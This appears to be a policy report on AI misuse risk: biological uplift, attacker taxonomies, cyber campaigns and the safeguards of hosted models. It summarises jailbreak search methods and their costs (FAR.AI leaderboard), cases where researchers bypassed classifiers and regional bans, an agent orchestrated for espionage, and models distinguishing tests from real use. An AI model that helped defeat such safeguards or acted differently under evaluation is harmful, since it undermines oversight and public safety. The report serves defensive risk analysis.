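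People with some training may gain more than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that a person with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, while a leading specialist mainly gains speed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) offers indirect support. It gave five agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained scientist could often supply a hint that a novice usually could not.

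Anthropic studied skilled users of Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its strongest models, in a defensive exercise. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model, graders could not reliably tell which teams had a plant disease specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists noticed some technical problems that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that AI can make up for much of the gap between neighbouring specialities.

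### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse includes five biological cases. All involved working scientists who had bypassed the company's ban on use from certain regions. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim they intended harm. Much of the work was dual-use, meaning the same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Claude later helped edit the same project's research papers, which described the changes as a loss of biological function. A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work on Anthropic's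 weakest models, and the company judged that the models had given mostly clerical help.

The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, with a central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifiers let the application through because it focused on weakening the virus. Two more researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, with stated medical aims. Anthropic had built its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and they allowed most of this work by design.

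These scientists had the training that the trial's novices lacked, and some probably had dangerous viruses in their laboratories. Any help from Claude could therefore matter more than the same help given to a beginner. But Anthropic saw mostly planning, writing and data analysis, so the cases don't show how much Claude helped with laboratory work. In 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It treats the cases as evidence that states of concern run dual-use research and want American AI for it, and does not claim that an attack is imminent.

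### Developers' thresholds for biological weapons

Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

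Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 label is partly a precaution, since Anthropic wrote in its earlier document on Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, and that it applies the matching protections anyway. The label therefore doesn't establish that someone with a science degree could make a weapon with the model's help.

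CB-2 has been harder to judge. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5, an earlier model, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves experts meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Anthropic reported that the model had few new ideas, made some errors of a factor of ten or more, and stated doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors.

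Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was somewhat better, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2. Graders estimated that work done with it would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results and agrees with Anthropic's decision. But he doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold.

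His doubt seems justified. The expert panels are small and can disagree widely. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. The capability elicitation problem also applies, since better instructions or extra software might overcome some of the weaknesses the decision depends on. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Results are also difficult to compare over time because the threshold for new weapons has changed, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

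Even if AI became much better at designing pathogens, an attacker would still have to do the physical work of making them. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and researchers then showed that it worked. The closest result they describe is 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria, with genomes that an AI model generated from a known virus family. For now, Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to the general public with strong biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for a less restricted version of the same underlying model.

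### Attacks on power, water and hospitals

A power or water company runs ordinary office computers and, usually on a separate network, the control systems that operate its switches and valves. A thief can profit from the office network alone, but an attacker who wants to cut off the supply has to reach the control systems, work out what each device does at that particular site, and give commands that the automatic protections don't override. The attacker must also cause damage that staff can't quickly repair or bypass by switching to manual operation.

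In December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened switches at substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. Both attacks came before capable AI agents, and they suggest that causing a long outage is much harder than breaking in.

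Hospitals are easier to disrupt because patients' care depends directly on ordinary computers, so attackers can cause harm without understanding medical equipment. In June 2024, criminals used ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

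Agents could help attackers most by making an unfamiliar site easier to understand. Anthropic argues that AI helps intruders understand unusual and obscure systems, which would matter for control systems that owners have built up piecemeal over decades. After the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 stole the files for a drone's vision system, it needed only several days to work out the system's design, its parts list and details of an unannounced product. A live power station is harder to study than stolen files, though, because a wrong command may alert the staff. Speed is also less useful to an attacker who must stay hidden for months, and Google has judged that current agent systems sacrifice stealth for speed.

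There is little evidence up to late 2026 that agents have given attackers control of physical equipment. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the ShinyHunters group, who broke into one energy company, claimed they could remotely control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance, so somebody who controlled enough chargers at once might affect other customers. But Anthropic reports only the claim, without the number of chargers or any sign that the intruders used them. The FBI's alert about ARTEX also covers energy organisations, but attackers would have to do much more than attack these organisations' networks to cause a blackout.

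An attack that spreads widely may be a more likely route to catastrophic damage than one that takes over a single plant. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It wiped ordinary computers, halting work at ports and factories that relied on them. The US government put the damage at about $10 billion, just short of the tens of billions that the Frontier Model Forum counts as large-scale harm. Agents have already shown that they can attack many organisations quickly, an ability that would be more useful for an attack like NotPetya than for a carefully prepared blackout.

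## Who the attackers are and what limits them

A threat model has to specify the attacker, because an agent's effect depends on what the attacker could already do without it. The hackers who released NotPetya worked for a government and had salaries, colleagues and years of practice. An agent that saved them a week would change little compared with one that let a teenager carry out the same attack alone.

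The same test result can mean very different things for different attackers. If an agent breaks into a practice network once in every 50 tries, at a cost of $200 a try, a novice with $400 can afford two tries and has about a 4% chance of success, while a gang with $100,000 can afford 500 tries and is almost certain to succeed. Testers who give an agent only two tries are in effect measuring what the novice could do with it.

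Developers often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic's policy described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million. Microsoft's referred to a "low-skilled actor" without defining the term, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers. Two companies can therefore report the same uplift even if they tested for quite different attackers. RAND had already told NIST in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) that developers needed more specific recommendations on threat profiles.

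### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

Technical sophistication is skill with AI. It ranges from typing prompts into an app, through running models and building systems of agents, to altering a model's weights and inventing new methods. Domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about biology, hacking or another relevant field without AI's help. Zhang rates the two separately because an excellent virologist may be bad at using agents.

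Organisation ranges from one person working alone to an institution of 100 or more people that can run several projects at once and keep its knowledge when members leave. Infrastructure is the equipment and systems the attacker can already use. The main distinctions are whether the attacker has anything the general public lacks and whether someone else could take it away.

Money here means what an attacker can still spend, including on AI. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers paid for more computation. The tiers reflect what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars.

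The time attackers spend on an attack ranges from under a day to more than six months. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, one in five attackers planned for ten days or less. Hackers that investigators caught in 2025 had typically been inside the victim's network for 14 days, but that figure excludes preparation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Zhang fills in the attributes for two imaginary attackers:

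| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Runs own models (tier 2 of 5) | Builds systems around models (3 of 5) |
| Domain knowledge | Graduate training in microbiology (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts, can follow a procedure (2 of 5) |
| Organisation | Works alone (1 of 5) | Five people, informal leader (2 of 5) |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory (2 of 4) | Commercial hacking tools, rented systems (3 of 4) |
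| Money | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time | One to six months (4 of 5) | One day to a week (2 of 5) |

The researcher and the criminals need different things from AI, even though a policy might call both "moderately capable". The researcher already understands the biology and would mainly want help with planning. A realistic test would give long planning tasks to trained people, so the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners is weak evidence about this attacker. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, and a test for them would measure how much faster they can acquire it with a model. Colleagues in a shared laboratory might notice what the researcher is doing, while the first to notice the criminals may be an AI provider or a victim.

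Readers could disagree about which tier some attackers belong in. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer AI apps, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication better than the second. The criminals' rented systems also fit awkwardly in a tier for infrastructure that attackers control themselves.

### The OC and AT scales

Many security plans use a simpler description. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) combined funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure into one scale of "operational capacity" with five levels:

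- OC1, amateur attempts: someone with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders: about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million.
- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, with state support.
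- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions: about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, with state support.

The levels describe operations, so an intelligence agency that assigns ten people to a minor target for a few months may be running something close to an OC3 operation. Each level includes the abilities of all lower levels. RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations at the top level. It also warns that cost can be a misleading measure for states because they build a tool once and use it many times.

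A single scale is convenient, but it doesn't suit attackers who are strong in some ways and weak in others. Zhang's graduate researcher has an OC1 budget but more time than OC2 allows, and their most important asset, access to a laboratory, is irrelevant to hacking. RAND's OC3 category is especially mixed because it includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists.

RAND designed the scale to work out how well an AI company must protect its model weights from thieves. A gang that could never steal weights from a well-guarded AI company might still do great damage to a hospital. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the scale into five "attacker tiers", AT1 to AT5, for people who use AI against third parties. AT1 attackers send phishing messages in bulk or use off-the-shelf malware. AT2 attackers trick companies by email or hold small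 firms to ransom, and AT3 attackers hold large firms to ransom. AT4 attackers exploit unknown flaws in well-defended organisations or break into a software supplier to reach its customers. AT5 attackers, who operate at the level of a state, disrupt critical infrastructure or compromise systems across a whole country.

The same number on the two scales doesn't mean the same attacker. The labels are easy to confuse because some researchers have used RAND's scale for ordinary crime. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates a ten-person ransomware gang that hopes to get about $100,000 from each victim as OC3.

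Each AT tier also pairs a type of attacker with a type of attack. This pairing works while only skilled groups attempt difficult attacks, but becomes less useful if agents let beginners attempt them too.

### Skill and orchestration in 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is the largest public attempt to rate real attackers who used AI. Guru and colleagues scored risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for what the model could contribute, and up to 30 for impact. They scored the model's contribution higher when the tools could act by themselves.

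Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, because an attack with no chance of success poses no risk however bad its effects would be. Guru and colleagues added them instead. If the factors were multiplied, somebody who had used Claude to write working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that person a score above zero, so investigators can still notice the case. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case looks and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

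Most accounts were preparing attacks, and about 84% used AI to hide from security products or interfere with them. The 54 accounts that used AI to spread through a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Attackers' skill was a poor guide to the risk they posed. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between a user's skill and the rest of their risk score was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

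Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous users: they build software around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Their main example is GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk. The operators had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source security tools. The agent explored networks, stole passwords and used them to gain further access, while people set the overall direction and handled the final removal of data.

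The evidence for this conclusion is limited, despite the large number of accounts. Guru and colleagues used a catalogue of techniques that has no entry for orchestration, so they could not count how many of the 832 users did it, and the argument depends heavily on one campaign. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and could have underrated experts who gave an agent brief instructions.

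Orchestration is a technical skill, and Zhang's taxonomy puts it in the third of five tiers of technical sophistication. The study therefore suggests that knowledge of hacking now matters less and the ability to build systems of agents matters more. That ability may not stay scarce for long, since attackers can already download ready-made agent systems such as ARTEX.

This makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack from how sophisticated it was. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated intrusion as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of an amateur. Anthropic's September 2026 report, as CyberScoop quotes it, concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

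### Why few groups seek mass casualties

Zhang's six attributes all describe an attacker's ability, not their intent. Intent also matters, because someone with a well-equipped laboratory is not a threat if they don't wish to hurt anyone.

Most people who misuse AI want something that mass death would not give them. A ransom gang needs victims who can pay and prefers not to become a government's top priority. Terrorist groups usually have political demands and claim to fight for some population, which an epidemic would probably also reach. They also need recruits, donors and places to hide, and could lose all three after an atrocity on that scale. Guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable than pathogens. States have the necessary scientists but risk retaliation and the disease spreading to their own people.

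Attackers with limited aims can still cause widespread damage. In May 2021, the criminal group DarkSide attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the region. DarkSide then said it only wanted money. An agent that acts faster than its operator can follow would make such accidents more likely.

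### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the clearest example of a group that had both the wish to kill on a very large scale and the resources to try. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. The movement had its own laboratories and thousands of members, including university-trained chemists and biologists. Zhang estimates that its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent, cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, more than 70 times the cost of the September 11 attacks.

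Between 1990 and 1995, Aum repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the Tokyo area, with no known casualties. Its anthrax was a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. Its sarin attacks were deadlier, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injuring thousands. Aum had intended far greater harm and had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never came close to producing that much.

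Aum's scientists had relevant degrees but no experience of making weapons. Zhang draws on a classification that calls such people "sub-experts", because they understand the theory but lack tacit knowledge. Aum's leaders also gave important jobs to loyal followers rather than the most competent ones, set unrealistic deadlines, and moved from one weapon to another before mastering any of them. Secrecy stopped the scientists from asking outsiders for help. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, Aum destroyed much of its stock. It later made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the result was impure.

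A knowledgeable adviser would have caught some of these mistakes. A modern group could get such advice from an AI model without having to recruit someone and trust them to keep quiet, although the provider of a hosted model might notice the questions. AI would have helped much less with Asahara's impatience, the faulty plant or the difficulty of releasing the weapons. The case supports the view that money and scientists are not enough, but it offers only limited reassurance about a group with better advice.

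### How many capable attackers there could be

Some analysts think malicious actors are too few and too inept for AI to change much. Aum's failures and the low cost of most terrorist plots support this view, as does the 2026 study of underground data that found criminals using AI mainly for routine, low-profit schemes. A related argument is that attackers don't automatically adopt whatever a model makes possible. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that testers should also examine whether attackers would use a capability and what they would gain. When it applied this approach to AI cybersecurity assistants, it found that models usually complied with requests but gave only moderately accurate help, and it judged the risk moderate. The accuracy finding is now badly out of date, but the argument about adoption still holds.

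The opposing view is that capable attackers are rare only because ability and intent are seldom found in the same person. Suppose 1,000 people in a country would willingly cause mass death and one person in 10,000 knows how. If ability and intent were unrelated, there would be about a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 had the knowledge. If AI gave that knowledge to one person in 100, about ten of the same 1,000 would have it. In reality, ability and intent are probably not independent, because years of training tend to give people a career to lose and colleagues who may notice something wrong. Someone who gets the knowledge from an AI model can skip those years.

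Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, applies a similar idea to states. He argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict the results, struggled with complicated secrecy rules, and could not assemble enough experts. Agents could most directly relieve the shortage of experts, but may do less to help a general predict the effects of cutting off another country's power.

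The number of extra successful attacks depends largely on how many more attempts AI causes. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI will draw less skilled people into the hardest kinds of intrusion and that most will fail. For attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended organisations, they assume that 1% of these extra attempts will succeed, compared with 20% of attempts by established attackers. They also assume only 5% more attempts, which would add one success for every 400 that already occur. If the newcomers instead made 20 times as many attempts as the established attackers, they would double the number of successes. All these figures are assumptions, and Anterola and colleagues warn that automated attacks could increase the number of attempts by orders of magnitude.

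The concern that agents will remove limits on attackers is therefore strongest for cybercrime, where many people already have a motive, an agent can do much of the work, and attackers lose little if an attempt fails. Far fewer people want to carry out a biological attack, and each attempt takes months of physical work, during which the attacker may fall ill or attract police attention. But a single successful attack could start an epidemic, so even a small increase in the number of competent attackers would matter.

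## Breaking the rules of a hosted model

The simplest way to obtain a capable agent is to open an account with an AI company and break its rules. Every request passes through the company's computers, so the company has more chances to intervene on this route than on any other. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses a full set of defences against this kind of misuse. Real companies use many of the same defences, and the gang that wants to extort a hospital would meet them in roughly the following order.

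### From sign-up to a police report

The hypothetical developer begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which confirm who is opening an account, as banks do. These checks are mainly meant to make it hard for a banned customer to return under another name. They don't reveal what the customer will ask for, and a criminal with genuine documents and no record would probably pass.

Checks on ordinary accounts can be much weaker than this. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who try to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies often use thousands of fake accounts. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

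Once the gang has an account, it has to get past the model's trained refusals. The model can consider the whole conversation and, when it works as an agent, the files and web pages it has read. But it can't check what users say about themselves, so a request to test a hospital's network may read the same whether or not the hospital has hired the sender. Trained refusals are also vulnerable to jailbreaks.

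A jailbreak that works on the model may still fail against the provider's classifiers. In Clymer and colleagues' example, one classifier checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and the reply together. Either can block the exchange and log it.

In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. "High-risk dual use" covers penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits, both of which security professionals do every day. Anthropic built classifiers to block both groups. They also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, but should allow benign work such as debugging. These classifiers don't cover fraud, so other safeguards would have to catch a gang running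 a romance scam.

Anthropic acknowledges that a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack only in who is doing the work and who authorised it. Its classifiers usually lack this information, so the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more honest users. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of every million cyber requests are malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 honest ones, so a single blocked request would be very weak evidence against a customer.

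A series of blocked requests is stronger evidence, and so is a pattern that no single request reveals. Attackers can spread harmful work over many innocent-looking requests. Providers defend against this by reviewing an account's whole history, together with any linked accounts, after the event. Because this takes time, an attacker who finishes within hours, like the credential thief Google described, may be done before anyone reviews the account. A provider also can't see all the requests if the attacker divides the work between companies.

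This kind of monitoring also needs records, which many businesses don't want a supplier to keep. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default of 30 days' retention for safety monitoring, but a biological attacker might plan for months. For customers with an agreement that Anthropic retains nothing, the company is introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated checks there. By default the customer does any human review, which should work well against one rogue employee but poorly if the managers are involved.

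If the gang keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends the account temporarily, then warns the customer and closes the account. Staff review the most serious cases and report the customer to the authorities. A ban stops the gang from getting more help through that account, but the gang keeps the code and advice it already has, as the rocket developers in Yemen kept their simulation tools. A banned customer may also return with a stolen account. Reporting the customer can lead to action against them, but the report is much more useful if the sign-up checks recorded a real name.

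The hypothetical developer also keeps repairing its defences. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found. Outside researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through an Anthropic programme, but Anthropic doesn't promise daily retraining.

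### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

These defences are hard to judge from a company's own description of them. In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that compares them by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

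Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 by combining components at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. They called a candidate universal for a domain if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

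Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal in at least one domain against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 that the red-teamer chose, 385 worked against Grok and 231 against Gemini. No candidate was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI's best-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would expect to pay for the first success. This is roughly the price of an attempt, multiplied by the number of candidates the attacker tries and the number of attempts on each.

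The attacker in this model tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to about 100 requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a request costs 5 cents, 5% of candidates pass the short trial, and one in 100 turns out to be universal. The attacker would make an average of about 13 requests per candidate and test about 100 candidates, for a total of about $64. Without the short trial, the search would cost about $515. The estimate rises if the successful candidates are very similar, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

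| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

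FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of only $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, which appears to be the simpler kind of average. It also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit for cases where the search found nothing. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak exists. The limit is the same in every such case, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol.

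All the dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include the models' usage fees but no wages. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people also checked, so the true number of successes is probably higher than reported. Timm and colleagues didn't test whether the harmful answers were correct. They also tested the models in text conversations, not as agents with tools, so the results provide little evidence about whether a jailbroken agent would complete a long attack.

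The study also left out attacks adapted to a particular model, which cost more but can work better against the strongest defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with several leading companies, Davies reported that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, though finding them had become much harder. His examples, including GPT-5, are older than the models on the leaderboard. Still, his experience suggests that someone might be able to jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though FAR.AI's result shows that they resist cheap, ready-made attacks.

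FAR.AI used the same tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Passing does not guarantee that a model is secure, but a model that fails lacks protections that other companies already use, such as independent filters on requests and replies, or monitoring of the reasoning it writes before answering.

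Grok's results show that protection in one domain need not extend to others. Ten of the red-teamer's candidates were universal in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the tests, so the table describes the position in July 2026.

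### Why the weakest provider matters

An attacker blocked by one company can try another. For a chemical question that all four models could answer, the attacker could choose the cheapest to jailbreak, which is Grok at $102 in FAR.AI's table. That price would stay the same even if Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to jailbreak. The attacker could also switch to a downloadable model.

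Strong safeguards still matter when the best-protected model can do something that the others can't. If only one model can find a certain kind of software flaw, attackers who want to use AI to find such flaws have to get past that model's safeguards. Trying several companies' models also takes time and leaves a record of refused requests, although each company normally sees only the requests sent to its own models.

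Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

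The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 depended on this kind of judgement. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with the order barring foreign nationals. Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. While the order was in force, the think tank CNAS (2026) described the severity of the findings as contested, with the administration stressing that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

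Anthropic had an interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor, but others can check its comparison by giving the same task to the other models. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to what other models already allow can also lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. A jailbreak of one poorly protected model appears to add little when rival models are poorly protected too.

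### How delay reduces the risk

A safeguard that attackers can eventually get round may still prevent harm if they give up first. Clymer and colleagues set out a way to estimate how often that would happen. They consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 each, who must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. (FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 is within that budget, so it doesn't establish that a novice couldn't afford to jailbreak the stronger models.)

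The first part of the model is a curve, p(t), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The second is a distribution, f(t), which describes how long attackers persist before they stop. If a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success, the expected annual damage is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The assistant's uplift is R when the company offers the assistant with safeguards, minus R when the company doesn't offer it.

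Safeguards shift the curve to the right. Suppose an attacker would need time w to reach a certain point with an unprotected assistant, and needs extra time E to get round the safeguards along the way. The same chance of success then comes only at w + E:

p_safeguarded(w + E) = p_unprotected(w)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year and evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself. Each attempt then takes twice as long as it would without safeguards.

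| Attacker gives up after | Attempts a year | Chance without the assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 months | 20 | 5% | 30% | 10% |

Two months of work with the safeguards achieves as much as one month without them, so each figure in the last column is the unprotected figure from the row above. An attacker who stops after a month has done only two weeks' worth of work, which is too little to succeed. Without the assistant, these attackers would succeed 1.3 times a year on average. An unprotected assistant would raise that to 10, and the safeguarded one to 2.6. The safeguards cut the uplift from 8.7 extra successes a year to 1.3, although an attacker who is patient enough can still get past them.

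The results depend heavily on how long attackers persist. If all 100 were willing to spend four months, they would succeed ten times a year with the safeguarded assistant, compared with five without it. There is no good way to measure the patience of people planning a mass-casualty attack, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys and call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

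The time needed to evade safeguards is easier to measure. The developer pays a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many answers each member gets over time. The team must be at least as skilled as the attackers and have a financial reason to succeed, so its members receive bonuses and should own no shares in the company. Whenever a real customer would have lost an account, the developer adds time to the member's total instead of banning them, since a ban would interrupt the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the results to account for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

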